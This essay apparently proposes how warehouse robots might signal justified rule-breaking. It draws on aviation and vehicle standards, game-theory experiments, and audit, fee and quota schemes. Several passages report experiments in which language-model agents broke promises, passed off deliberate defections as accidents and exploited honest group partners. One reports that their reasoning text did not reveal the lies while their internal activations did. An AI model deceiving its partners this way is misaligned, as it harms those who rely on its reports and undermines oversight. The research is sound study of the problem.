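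None of these descriptions has a field for the reason. A car that crosses a red light to let an ambulance through would set the same flag as one whose driver is looking at a phone. Another car approaching the junction should brake in both cases, so the reason matters mainly afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether the crossing was justified. The vehicle in FDOT's entry sends only a temporary identifier, which lets others follow it through the junction without learning its identity. This protects the driver's privacy but makes it harder to connect the warning with a later explanation.

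ETSI's *ITS CDD*, a European dictionary for such messages, has a cause called "signalViolation", with a more specific code for when "a stop sign violation is detected". Whoever detects a violation could use this code, so it doesn't show that the car decided to commit one. The American flag doesn't prove a decision either, since software can predict from speed and distance that a distracted driver won't stop in time.

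Another flag in J2735 reports that a car's hazard lights are on. It warns drivers who can't see the car, such as those round a bend, but it is as ambiguous as the lights themselves. For the stop-line flag to work as a deviation signal, the standard would need to add at least a short reason code, an indication of whether the car chose the manoeuvre, and a way to signal that the manoeuvre is over. A vehicle with permission to cross on red would also need a way to prove it, such as the certificates that emergency vehicles can carry.

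### A signal plan for the aisle

A's battery is heating up but not yet burning, so A has a few seconds to spare, like Autoland and unlike a crew with a collision warning. It should stop first, because B will then take twenty seconds to cover the 30 metres between them, instead of the ten it would take if both kept moving, even if B receives no message. A then sends B the code, the temperature reading and the request to back out, because B has to act on them. It sends the fleet manager the same facts, and the manager warns every robot near the aisle.

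Aviation has a similar relay. In the UK CAA's list of phrases, the crew calls "emergency descent" and states its intentions, and the controller then broadcasts a warning to all aircraft in the vicinity, with any instructions they need. The crew only has to speak once, and the controller knows better which aircraft are in the way. A relay through the manager fails if the manager is overloaded or out of contact, so A should also broadcast a minimal alarm itself, giving only the aisle and "fire risk". It also needs a light and its spoken sentence to warn people, and it can repeat the sentence while it moves.

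A should then wait for B to acknowledge, as the overtaking ship does, but only up to a limit the fleet has set in advance. After that, it should move off slowly, watching for B. If the battery catches fire during the wait, the case becomes more like a collision warning, so A should move as soon as the path is clear and send the message while moving, without waiting for an answer.

When A reaches the container, it sends "clear, arrows apply again", and the manager acknowledges the message. B can then tell that another robot coming the wrong way is not part of the same emergency. If the sensor turns out to be faulty, A should send a correction on every channel that carried the original claim, so that nobody keeps acting on it.

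The table compares the signals by what an observer learns from them, when they come relative to the deviation, and how an observer knows that the exception is over.

| Signal | Meaning | Timing | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Autoland | Emergency, presumed cause, destination, runway and time to landing | Alarm about 25 seconds before the turn, then repeated | None for the emergency itself; after landing, a message that the runway is blocked |
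| "TCAS RA" | Leaving the clearance to avoid a collision; stop giving instructions | As soon as possible after the manoeuvre starts | "Clear of conflict", which the controller acknowledges |
| Code 7400 | Drone has lost its control link and should be following its stored plan | During | Remote pilot regains the link and coordinates with controllers |
| Code 7600 | Radio failure, following the expected route | During | Radio contact returns or the aircraft lands |
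| Code 7601 (EU) | Radio failure, landing soon in clear weather | During | Radio contact returns or the aircraft lands |
| Two red lights on a ship | Can't keep out of the way; no specific cause | During | Crew switches the lights off |
| Overtaking signal in a narrow channel | Intends to pass and needs the other ship to make room | Before, and the other ship must agree | No separate signal; the pass is visible |
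| Hazard lights | Obstruction or danger, either this car or something ahead | Usually during | Lights go off, but the next move remains unclear |
| Stop-line flag in J2735 | Expects to cross without stopping; no reason | Before | No separate message; the flag goes off |
| Robot A in the aisle | Driving against the arrows, battery temperature, request to back out | Before if there is time, then repeated | "Clear, arrows apply again", which the manager acknowledges |

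## When an unbacked message is enough

A gives up nothing by sending its signal, and so far B has simply believed it. Such messages, known as cheap talk, can fail completely. If observers ignore all messages, senders have no reason to make them informative, and observers are then right to ignore them. As *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises, such messages can still carry information if the two sides' interests are sufficiently aligned or the sender has built up a reliable record over repeated meetings.

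A and B only partly meet these conditions. Both lose from a feud, but A would gain each time it got right of way without deserving it. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much unbacked messages can help them. The most useful experiments include noise, because honest players then have accidents to explain and liars can copy their excuses.

### What a believed excuse is worth

*It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) and *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) report experiments in which people played almost the same game. After every round the match continues with probability 7/8, so it lasts eight rounds on average. A player who cooperates loses 2 points, and the partner gains 3, 4 or 8, depending on the session. Defecting changes neither score. The computer reverses each chosen move with probability 1/8, and the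 players know this.

Suppose both players cooperate until either of them defects, and then defect for the rest of the match. Take the version in which cooperating gives the partner 3 points. When both mean to cooperate, each gets 7/8 × (3 − 2) = 0.875 points per round on average. When both mean to defect, the occasional reversal still brings each of them 1/8 × (3 − 2) = 0.125 per round, or 1 point over eight rounds. Both moves come out as cooperation with probability 49/64, so the value V of a match that starts cooperatively is

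V = 0.875 + 7/8 × (49/64 × V + 15/64 × 1), which gives V ≈ 3.27.

A player that defects on purpose gets 7/8 × 3 − 1/8 × 2 = 2.375 points in that round and about 1.09 afterwards, for a total of 3.47. This is slightly more than a player scores by cooperating, so this kind of cooperation isn't stable. If the players could see each other's intentions and responded only to those, accidents would never end the cooperation. Cooperating would then be worth 0.875 × 8 = 7 points, compared with 3.25 for a deliberate defection. The table gives the same calculation for all three versions.

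| Partner's gain from cooperation | Only moves visible: cooperate / defect on purpose | Intentions visible: cooperate / defect on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.27 / 3.47 | 7 / 3.25 |
| 4 | 6.54 / 5.43 | 14 / 5 |
| 8 | 19.63 / 13.30 | 42 / 12 |

With a gain of 4 or 8, cooperation is stable even when players see only moves, but accidents destroy more than half of its value. With a gain of 3, players of this type can cooperate only if they know each other's intentions.

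Free messages could supply that knowledge if everyone were honest. But a player whose excuses always worked could defect in every round, blame the computer each time, and collect 2.375 × 8 = 19 points instead of 7. Arechar and colleagues note that adding free messages does not change the game's set of pure-strategy equilibria. Any improvement has to come from players being more honest than their payoffs give them reason to be, or from messages helping them settle on cooperation that was already stable.

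### Seeing intentions and being told about them

Rand and colleagues tested 338 people at Harvard. Of these, 84 saw both the move their partner chose and the move the computer carried out, so nobody could lie. The others saw only the resulting move, or played without errors. Arechar and colleagues tested 312 people in Nottingham, 158 of whom had to send a message with every move, either "I chose A" (cooperate) or "I chose B" (defect). The partner saw the message and the resulting move together, after choosing their own move. The table shows how often people cooperated over all rounds.

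| Experiment and partner's gain | Only moves visible | Intentions visible | Intentions stated | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, 3 | 32% | 60% | – | 49% |
| Rand and colleagues, 8 | 59% | 75% | – | 78% |
| Arechar and colleagues, 3 | 25% | – | 21% | – |
| Arechar and colleagues, 4 | 33% | – | 44% | – |

When players could see each other's intentions, cooperation returned to about the level of a game without accidents. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, 82% of players' next choices matched the intention. Rand and colleagues estimate that about 15% of players still punished moves they could see were accidents in the version with a gain of 3, and practically none did in the version with a gain of 8. Most of the comparison sessions came from an earlier study by the same group, so this wasn't a single randomised experiment, but the differences are large.

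Stated intentions worked much less well than observed ones. In the version with a gain of 3, which both teams used, cooperation nearly doubled when players could see intentions but did not rise when they could only hear about them. Messages may even have reduced cooperation. The share of people who opened a match by cooperating fell from 39% to 28% when they could send messages, just short of conventional significance (p = 0.063), though the fall over all rounds could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Arechar and colleagues suggest that claims of good intentions made players more suspicious when nobody had much reason to keep cooperating.

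With a gain of 4, messages raised opening cooperation from 47% to 60%. Cooperation is stable in this version but risky. By the arithmetic above, a player that cooperates until the first defection earns more than a constant defector only if at least about 57% of the other players do the same. The observed rates happen to fall on either side of that threshold, but its exact value doesn't mean much because real players were more lenient than the player in this calculation. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that talk reassures people who would cooperate if they expected others to.

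### Most messages were true and most excuses were false

Players in Nottingham sent an honest message with 78% of their moves when the gain was 4, and with 68% when it was 3. Nearly all of them lied at least once (92% and 98%, respectively), but most lied in fewer than a third of their messages.

Messages that come with a defection are much less honest than messages in general, and they are the ones B needs to judge. Only 24% of the defections that came with a claim to have cooperated were real accidents in the better-paying version, and only 8% in the other.

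Out of every 100 moves in the better-paying version, about 44 were honest attempts to cooperate, and the computer turned five or six of these into defections, which gave the player a true excuse. About 21 were deliberate defections with a false claim to have cooperated, and 18 of those went through as defections. So true excuses made up roughly a quarter of all excuses, even though nearly four messages in five were honest, because honest players rarely had anything to excuse while liars needed an excuse every time.

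People nevertheless gave an excuse some credit, once. The table shows how often they responded to a defection by cooperating.

| Partner's behaviour | Gain of 4 | Gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated honestly, then defected and claimed to have cooperated | 52% | 31% |
| Cooperated honestly, then defected and admitted it | 29% | 14% |
| Defected and claimed to have cooperated, twice in a row | 16% | 7% |

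Withdrawing credit after a second excuse is sensible, since two accidents in a row have a probability of only 1/64. The case for accepting the first excuse is less obvious if three out of four excuses are lies. An earlier version of the study, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), helps to explain why accepting it can be worthwhile. For the game with a gain of 4, it compares people who always opened with honest cooperation to everyone else, in matches where the partner's first move was a defection with an excuse. The honest cooperators earned 0.18 points per round less than the others if the excuse was false, and 0.30 more if it was true, because they went on to cooperate with a partner who wanted to. Overall, the two groups earned almost the same. Only 53 of these matches involved the honest cooperators, so the figures show that trusting a first excuse can leave people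 about as well off, but not that it makes them better off.

Lying was at least as profitable as honesty. In the version with a gain of 3, players classified by the researchers as always defecting while claiming to cooperate earned 0.39 points per round, more than any other type. With a gain of 4 they earned 0.99, while cooperative players averaged 0.91. Yet only about 6% of the Nottingham players played that way, and Arechar and colleagues suspect that the others disliked lying or never discovered how well it paid. A warehouse can't count on either, because a robot has no dislike of lying unless somebody builds it in, and a program that learns from its payoffs may well discover that lying is profitable.

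### Talking once or throughout

The Nottingham players could send only two messages, and free conversation can have much larger effects. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let people chat either before a match or before every round. Chatting before a match led to very high cooperation at the start. That was enough to keep cooperation high when players could observe each other well, but they needed to keep talking when their information about each other's moves was unreliable.

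*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the same payoffs in a game without noise. Most of its 234 participants played against the language model GPT-5.2. Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one conversation before each match and 85% with a conversation before every round. Anwar and Georgalos think the extra conversations added almost nothing because the model opened cooperatively and rarely defected first, so there was no breakdown in cooperation to repair.

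Together, these results suggest that a fleet can agree on its norms in advance but also needs a communication channel during work, because that is when agents can misread what happens. They also show that a test without noise reveals little about a deviation signal. In the game with GPT-5.2, for example, a channel that was open in every round looked almost useless.

### Pairs of language-model agents

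Tirapongprasert and colleagues combined noise and free-form messages in games between agents built on Gemma-3-12B, a small language model from 2025. The games had the usual payoffs and a 10% error rate. Each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its move, and the other agent read it before its next decision. A line in the prompt gave each agent a persona. Neutral agents had no instructions beyond the game, benevolent ones had to value the other's payoff as much as their own, and deceptive ones could mislead the other if they thought it would serve their interests. The researchers ran 15 games for each pairing of personas, with and without messages.

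Messages made neutral agents more forgiving. After both agents had defected, a neutral agent cooperated again with probability 0.22 when it could exchange messages and 0.09 when it couldn't. If that chance is the same in every round, the average wait before it cooperates again falls from about eleven rounds to four or five. In one game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, and one of them announced its defection but said it hoped they could both cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept cooperating until the end.

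That announcement is close to a deviation signal, although it gave no reason. It worked because neutral agents' messages were informative. A neutral agent's message removed about half a bit of uncertainty about its next move, compared with only 0.02 bits for a deceptive agent's message. One bit would settle a question with two equally likely answers. Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84%. The count includes passing off a deliberate defection as an accident.

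The deceivers gained little from this in pairs. A deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points per round against a neutral one, while two neutral agents averaged 2.33 against each other. Once a partner stopped cooperating, further promises were useless. The researchers also simulated a population in which personas that earned more became more common. Without messages, a population of deceivers could sustain itself in 26% of the resampled estimates, but deceivers died out when agents could send messages.

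Neither the messages nor the agents' private reasoning reliably revealed which agents were deceptive. A classifier given only the text of the reasoning did no better than chance at distinguishing promises that deceptive agents meant to break from those they meant to keep. A classifier given the model's internal activations separated the two perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises were ones the agent meant to keep. An operator with access to A's model might therefore detect a lie that B cannot.

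Messages helped, but these agents still didn't cooperate much. Benevolent agents meant to cooperate in 28% of rounds without messages and in only 33% with them. The game was also fairly favourable to talk, since it resembles the Nottingham version in which talk helped. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, and by the calculation used for the human experiments, that makes cooperation just stable even without messages (8.0 points against 7.7 for a deliberate defection).

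The main weakness is that all of this evidence comes from one small model and from personas the researchers wrote. The gap between 84% and 1.1% shows that a sentence in a prompt can greatly change a model's honesty, but not how often agents would lie without such prompting.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check with larger models and no deceptive persona. Groups of five agents announced their moves and then chose, over ten rounds without noise, in six games. The rate of broken announcements depended mostly on the game, ranging from 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2, from 10% to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 0% to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so misleading the others brings little benefit. This agrees with the theory that talk is informative when interests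 are aligned. The variation between games also means that an honesty score from one game does little to predict honesty in another.

The models also interpreted announcements differently. In one game, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each has an incentive to order the expensive meal. Each gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. A single Llama agent playing with four Claude agents acted as though their announcements were binding and ordered the cheap meal when they said they would. It averaged 0.02 points, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and never closed. A visiting robot could be in the same position in a fleet whose other robots treat announcements as bargaining moves.

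Even a high level of honesty doesn't guarantee cooperation. When Claude and GPT agents shared the bill, they began by announcing cheap orders and placing expensive ones. By the fourth round they announced their expensive orders truthfully, and their trust ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They had learned to predict each other, but they still didn't cooperate, and their payoffs stayed at 2 points throughout.

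### Why a liar does better in a group

Tirapongprasert and colleagues repeated their comparison with four agents that shared a supply of apples. Each round, an agent either harvests and shares the harvested apples equally with the other harvesters, or cleans up waste and gets nothing. Waste grows by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so two of the four agents must clean to keep it steady. The harvest starts to shrink once waste passes 15 units and falls to zero at 100. The table gives average payoffs per round for a lone agent of one persona among three of another, first without messages and then with them.

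| Group | Lone agent | Each of the other three | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 3.76 → 7.13 | 2.14 → 1.38 | 10.18 → 11.27 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 3.92 → 7.87 | 2.03 → 1.21 | 10.01 → 11.50 |
| Neutral among benevolent | 4.03 → 1.50 | 1.72 → 2.39 | 9.19 → 8.67 |
| Benevolent among neutral | 2.03 → 2.17 | 2.45 → 2.07 | 9.38 → 8.38 |

Messages nearly doubled the deceiver's payoff and reduced everyone else's. The deceiver had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other three each cleaned in 71% to 78% of rounds, compared with about 62% when nobody could talk. That is an average of 2.1 to 2.3 cleaners per round, enough to do all the necessary work without the deceiver. The extra cleaning raised the group's total payoff, but the deceiver's own payoff rose by more than the total did.

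In a pair, the victim of a lie can stop cooperating with the liar, and nobody else suffers. In the group game, an agent can refuse to clean, but this also spoils the harvest for the honest agents. If all four stop cleaning, the apples are gone about eleven rounds after waste passes the threshold. The honest agents had no way to exclude only the deceiver, so they had to either tolerate the deception or harm themselves.

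The researchers add that a lie to a whole group leaves no particular agent responsible for challenging it. That may have contributed, but the other agents could tell who the deceiver was, because every agent's prompt included a record of who had harvested and who had cleaned. Knowing who the liar is doesn't help much unless the others can do something that affects only the liar.

Talk also had mixed effects in the two groups without a deceiver. A neutral agent among benevolent ones earned much less once the agents could talk, which suggests that messages help a group deal with an agent that is selfish but truthful. But the total payoff fell in both groups, because the agents coordinated on too much cleaning and left apples unpicked. In a warehouse, the equivalent would be four robots all stopping for A when only B was in its path.

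If A lies about its battery, B can refuse to back out the next time they meet in the aisle. But the whole fleet shares the emergency code that A used. If B responds to the lie by distrusting the code, it harms the next robot with a real fire, just as a refusal to clean would have harmed the honest agents. B can limit its distrust to A only if each warning identifies its sender and B keeps a separate record for each robot. If warnings are anonymous, or carry a temporary identifier that changes before the next meeting, the code's credibility becomes another common good that a liar can use up.

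Unbacked messages may be enough for robots that can identify the sender, meet often, gain a lot from cooperating and lose little by believing one false claim. Those conditions don't hold for a robot that visits only once or a claim that would stop the whole warehouse.

### A reason is different from an excuse

None of these experiments includes a player with a good private reason to defect. In the noisy games, honest players had only accidental defections to excuse, whereas A drove the wrong way on purpose.

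Suppose A could send only the two messages from Nottingham. It could admit that it chose to defect, which people forgave 29% of the time, or falsely claim that it meant to cooperate, which they forgave 52% of the time. A would do worse by being honest, even though its battery was burning. Making intentions visible, which worked so well for Rand and colleagues, would only confirm that A meant to defect.

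The language-model agents could write whatever they liked, including reasons for their actions, but they never had a good reason to defect. Defecting always helped the defector at the other's expense, and no round contained a hidden danger that both would have wanted to avoid. Any message that claimed a good reason would have been false, so an observer would have been right to learn to ignore reasons in this game.

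It is hard to predict whether reasons would work better or worse than excuses. Emergencies in a warehouse are presumably much rarer than one move in eight, so honest robots would send far fewer true claims, and a few pretenders could make most claims false. On the other hand, B can check the battery with a heat camera, while it cannot look inside A to tell whether a wrong turn was an accident.

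## Making false claims unprofitable

Agents often gained by lying in the experiments with unbacked messages. The operator of a warehouse fleet can change that by making sure a robot loses more than it gains from a false claim. The operator can charge for the signal, audit some claims and fine the false ones, limit how many exceptions each robot may claim, or accept emergency codes only from robots that hold a credential.

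### When a lie stops paying

Suppose a pretender gains g points when others believe its claim. It pays c to send the claim, the fleet audits each claim with probability q, and a robot whose claim turns out to be false pays a fine F. The lie then costs c + qF on average, so it doesn't pay if

c + qF > g.

An honest robot makes a different comparison. The pretender could simply have kept to the arrows, whereas the honest robot has to turn round anyway and will suffer a sanction s if it says nothing. Auditors also make mistakes. If they reject a true claim with probability e, the honest robot does better to signal as long as

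c + eqF < s.

Two of these numbers come from the ten-round game between A and B, where a believed false claim gained 2 points and an honest A lost 6 points to retaliation. Suppose the fee is 1 point, the audit rate 20%, the fine 6 points and the error rate 10%. The pretender loses 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2 points on average, slightly more than it gains. The honest robot loses 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 6 = 1.12 points on average, far less than the 6 it saves. The table compares this scheme with simpler ones at the same audit and error rates.

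| Scheme | Pretender pays | Honest robot pays | Pretender's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fee of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fee of 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Audits with a fine of 6 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| Fee of 1, audits with a fine of 6 | 2.2 | 1.12 | −0.2 |
| Audits with a fine of 11 | 2.2 | 0.22 | −0.2 |

Both robots pay the same flat fee, but it can still separate them because the honest robot would give up as many as 6 points to avoid a feud and the pretender at most 2. Without a fine, the fee must exceed 2 points to deter the pretender, and the honest robot pays all of it in every emergency. With a fine, the honest robot pays only when an audit goes wrong, so it loses an average of a tenth of a point for each point of deterrence.

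The combined scheme only narrowly deters lying. If auditors miss more than one lie in six, the fee and fine take less than 2 points from the pretender on average, and lying becomes profitable again. The gain from lying also varies between robots. A robot that would earn 4 points by getting a late order out on time would still lie, and the fleet would have to audit more than half of all claims to deter it with the same fee and fine.

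### Choosing the cost and the audit

The best deterrent hardly affects honest robots. Suppose every robot that reports a fire risk must drive to the fireproof container, hand over its load and wait ten minutes for an inspection. An honest robot was going there anyway, but one that lied to save time loses the time it meant to save. This doesn't work if the robot lied for another reason, such as to clear an aisle for another robot from the same company.

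A fee can also deter honest robots. If it exceeds the sanction, they will deviate silently or leave the battery where it is. When the fire mainly threatens other companies' goods, A's operator pays the whole fee while others get most of the benefit, so even a moderate fee may deter it.

Auditing less and fining more would save work, but it would expose honest robots to larger fines. With an audit rate of 2% and a fine of 60 points, both robots lose as many points on average as before, but one honest emergency in 500 now ends in that fine, which is ten times the sanction that the signal was meant to avoid. A cautious operator might therefore configure its robots not to signal. Large fines are also hard to collect, which is the main reason to keep a fee even though it looks wasteful in the table.

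The error rate depends partly on what auditors look for. If they ask whether the battery leaked, they will fine a robot that acted on a faulty sensor. If they ask whether the robot had logged a dangerous reading before it turned round, they will clear that robot, but they will also clear one that tampered with its sensor to fake the reading. So auditors who excuse honest mistakes more often will probably also miss more lies.

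Once fines have deterred nearly all lies, inspectors find almost nothing, and the fleet manager has a reason to stop paying for audits. Lying then becomes profitable again. To prevent this, the manager should fix the audit rate in advance and randomly choose which claims to audit.

### Ten exceptions in a hundred rounds

Under a quota, each robot may claim a set number of exceptions in a period, and the others treat any further deviation as a defection. This requires no fees or inspections. Suppose each of 100 rounds has a 10% chance of justifying an exception, independently of the other rounds. An honest robot needs 10 exceptions on average, but it may need 6 or 14. The figures below follow from the binomial distribution.

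| Allowance | Chance that an honest robot runs out | Real emergencies left uncovered, on average | False claims an opportunist can fit in, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 20% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 4% | 0.1 | 5.1 |

The opportunist in the last column has as many real emergencies as anyone else but also lies when it would gain points. It has no reason to lie early because a false claim gains 2 points but uses up an exception that could save it 6 points later. Its best plan is to keep its exceptions for real emergencies and use any left over to lie in the last few rounds. False claims are therefore likely at the end of each period, and staggering the periods would at least keep the robots from all lying in the same week.

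A pretender that never expects an emergency has no reason to save its exceptions, so the quota doesn't deter it, but it does limit the damage. With an allowance of 10 exceptions, the pretender gains 20 points in 100 rounds, compared with 200 if the others believed it every time.

With an allowance of 10 claims, an honest robot loses about 7 points per 100 rounds, because an average of 1.2 emergencies go uncovered at 6 points each. With the combined fee and audit, it would lose about 11 points over ten emergencies. But under the allowance, the whole loss falls on robots that happen to have more than ten emergencies. A better rule would be to audit every claim beyond the allowance. With the same fine of 6 points and no fee, an honest robot would then lose an average of 0.6 points per extra emergency instead of 6, and a robot that faked an emergency would lose 6 points to gain 2.

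Setting the allowance also requires knowing how often emergencies happen. If a heatwave raises the rate from 10% to 15%, an honest robot will exceed even an allowance of 15 about 43% of the time. A faulty batch of batteries would be worse, because emergencies would no longer be independent and many robots would exceed their allowances at the same time.

### Why a budget encourages honesty

The opportunist's reasoning is an instance of a general result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005). The paper gives the example of two people who vote on a series of choices between two options, and who may each care a little or a lot about any choice. When they disagree, the better outcome is the one preferred by the person who cares more, but if simply asked, each would always claim to care a lot. Now suppose they face two such choices, and each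 may claim a strong preference in only one. Each person is then in effect saying which choice matters more to them, and has no reason to lie about it.

In the general version, the designer links K independent copies of a decision. Each agent reports its preferences for all of them, and must report each type of preference as often as that type is expected to occur. The designer then decides every copy as if the reports were true. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that an equilibrium exists in which agents lie only when the required frequencies force them to, and that the share of copies on which they lie goes to zero as K grows. The result requires a decision rule that is efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would raise one agent's expected payoff without lowering another's. Under such a rule, an agent can't gain by swapping two of its reports. The mechanism uses no payments, and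 coalitions can't gain much by manipulating it.

*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the original paper's definition of approximate truthfulness by loosening a bound. The theorem holds with the looser bound.

Scale has the same effect in the warehouse example. If the allowance equals the expected number of emergencies, an honest robot has no allowance left for about 12% of its emergencies over 100 rounds, 4% over 1,000 and 1% over 10,000. This share falls even though the robot's chance of running out at some point rises towards one half.

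The theorem only partly applies here. Agents in the model know their preferences in all K decisions before they report any, whereas A learns about its emergencies one at a time and can't tell whether a worse one is coming. The model's budget is also exact, so an agent with fewer emergencies than expected would have to invent some. A fleet's budget would only be a ceiling, which is closer to the special case that Jackson and Sonnenschein credit to Townsend (1982), in which two parties share risk and the contract limits how often the one with a variable income may report a bad period.

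Fees and fines have to exceed what a pretender gains, and the fleet can only guess that amount. A quota can be set without knowing it. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a receiver that fixes in advance how often it will take each action overall, then matches its actions to the information it gets as closely as those limits allow. Such a rule remains optimal even when the receiver doesn't know what the sender wants or what information the sender can provide.

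### How states suspend their trade commitments

Trade agreements combine several of these devices. A state that has promised low tariffs may want to raise them when a surge of imports threatens an industry at home. Its trading partners can't easily tell whether the industry is in real trouble or the government is favouring a lobby. A safeguard clause lets the state temporarily suspend its commitment without violating the agreement. The best-known is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now administered by the World Trade Organization (WTO), which covers an industry that is suffering "serious injury".

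The state has to investigate before imposing a safeguard. During the investigation, foreign exporters may present evidence and respond to what others have said, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The agency's *Trade Guide* adds that the state must give public notice and let interested parties comment. A safeguard normally lasts no more than four years, but it can be extended to eight, or to ten for developing countries. The state must relax it gradually.

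Compensation takes the form of trade concessions of roughly equal value. If the parties can't agree on it, the exporting states may withdraw equivalent concessions of their own, but they must wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms. After a safeguard ends, the state must normally wait at least two years before protecting the same product again, and longer if the safeguard lasted longer. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* requires a state that wants to restrict some exporters more than others to consult the other members and give a committee a "clear demonstration" that its reasons are justified. The state can't extend such a measure beyond the initial period.

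The investigation serves as an audit, compensation as a fee, and the waiting period as a limit on repeated use. The importing state conducts the audit itself, which is a weakness, but national investigators can be strict with their own industries. Of 92 American petitions between 1975 and 1990, only 13 led to protection for the industry and another 7 to adjustment assistance.

In *A Theory of Managed Trade* (1990), the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger model why trading partners tolerate such exceptions. No world government enforces trade agreements, so a state keeps its tariffs low only while future cooperation is worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. In their model, a surge in trade increases that gain. If the agreement still required the same low tariff, the state would cheat and cooperation would collapse, so both sides do better if the agreement lets the state raise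 its tariff temporarily. Everyone in the model can see the surge.

In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (2005), Bagwell and Staiger assume that only the government knows how much political pressure it is under, so it could exaggerate. One remedy they study is a rule that using the escape clause now restricts its use later. A government under mild pressure would then rather save its exception for a worse time, as the opportunistic robot does.

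### A price for leaving and coming back

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a penalty instead. In its model, two states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and domestic politics changes their temptation to defect from one round to the next. Each state can cooperate, defect, or defect and openly pay a penalty k. The other state keeps cooperating if the penalty is paid, but cooperation ends for good if either state defects without paying.

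Without the paid option, cooperation survives every shock only if

δ > B / (R − P + B),

where δ is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one, B is the largest temptation that can arise, and R and P are the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the warehouse, R − P = 2. Suppose the temptation is usually 2 points but rises to 6 in an emergency. Cooperation is then stable only if δ exceeds 6/8, or 0.75.

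Let δ be 0.7. Future cooperation is then worth 0.7/0.3 × 2 ≈ 4.7 points, which outweighs the 2 points a robot gains from an ordinary temptation but not the 6 it gains in an emergency, so the first emergency ends cooperation permanently. Now add an exit that lets a robot defect and then return to cooperation if it forfeits 3 points. The robot won't forfeit 3 points to gain 2, but in an emergency it will forfeit 3 to gain 6. If the exit required only 1 point, the robot would use it in every round and the norm would have no effect. If it required 5, the robot would rather defect without using the exit and give up future cooperation. The forfeit therefore has to be between 2 and about 4.7 points, with the upper limit slightly lower because the other robot will sometimes use the exit too.

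The deviating state accepts this penalty to keep its partners' cooperation, so nobody has to impose it by force. The institution only checks that the penalty was carried out and tells the other states. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach. Companies might similarly be more willing to let their robots join a shared fleet if breaking a norm in an emergency didn't permanently count against them.

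But an agent's willingness to spend points shows how much it wants to deviate, not whether its reason is good. A robot with a very valuable late order would spend 3 points as readily as one with a burning battery. This matters less in Rosendorff and Milner's model, where partners tolerate an escape because they expect to need one themselves. A fleet that wants to reserve exceptions for safety also needs audits.

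A well-chosen penalty for claiming an exception also fails if agents can claim a different exception with a smaller penalty. Antidumping rules let a state raise tariffs on imports sold at "less than fair value". Because the state is accusing the exporter of unfair trade, it avoids the compensation that a safeguard requires. Rosendorff and Milner report that states had invoked the antidumping clause more than 2,000 times since 1970. They offer this and other cases as illustrations and leave a proper test to others, but it is fairly clear that if warehouse robots lose a point for reporting a fire and nothing for reporting an obstacle, those in a hurry will report obstacles.

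GATT also allows a state to deviate from its commitments when its essential security interests require it. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes the American position that each state decides for itself whether it qualifies, and that WTO judges may not review the decision. The United States is largely alone in this view. If this view were right, a state could claim the exception falsely with little risk, so the claim would be weak evidence of a real security need.

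Even a thoroughly audited exception can encourage the emergencies it covers. If governments may raise tariffs whenever political pressure is high, industries have a reason to create pressure. An operator whose robots get right of way when their batteries overheat has slightly less reason to replace old batteries. An audit should therefore check the battery's maintenance record as well as its temperature.

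A fleet can avoid some claims by leaving some leeway in the norm. States often commit to a maximum tariff but charge less, so they can make small increases without invoking an exception. Robots could similarly be allowed to reverse two metres against the arrows without explanation. They would sometimes do so for no good reason, but the fleet would not have to judge trivial cases.

### Certificates for emergency vehicles

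A credential controls who may make a claim. Connected cars in Europe broadcast their position, speed and role in a "cooperative awareness message" between one and ten times a second. Any radio could in principle transmit the words "emergency vehicle", so the specification from ETSI (2014), the European standards body, requires senders to sign their messages with a certificate that lists what they are allowed to claim.

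Each permission is one bit. One bit lets a vehicle describe itself as an emergency vehicle, another lets it request right of way, and a third lets it request free crossing at a traffic light. A tow truck can have a "rescue" permission, which gives it no privileges in traffic. The receiver accepts a message only if the certificate is valid and grants the permissions the message uses. If an ordinary car sets the emergency field, other cars' software will reject the message, however convincing the rest is. ETSI (2024) still includes signing permissions among its conformance tests.

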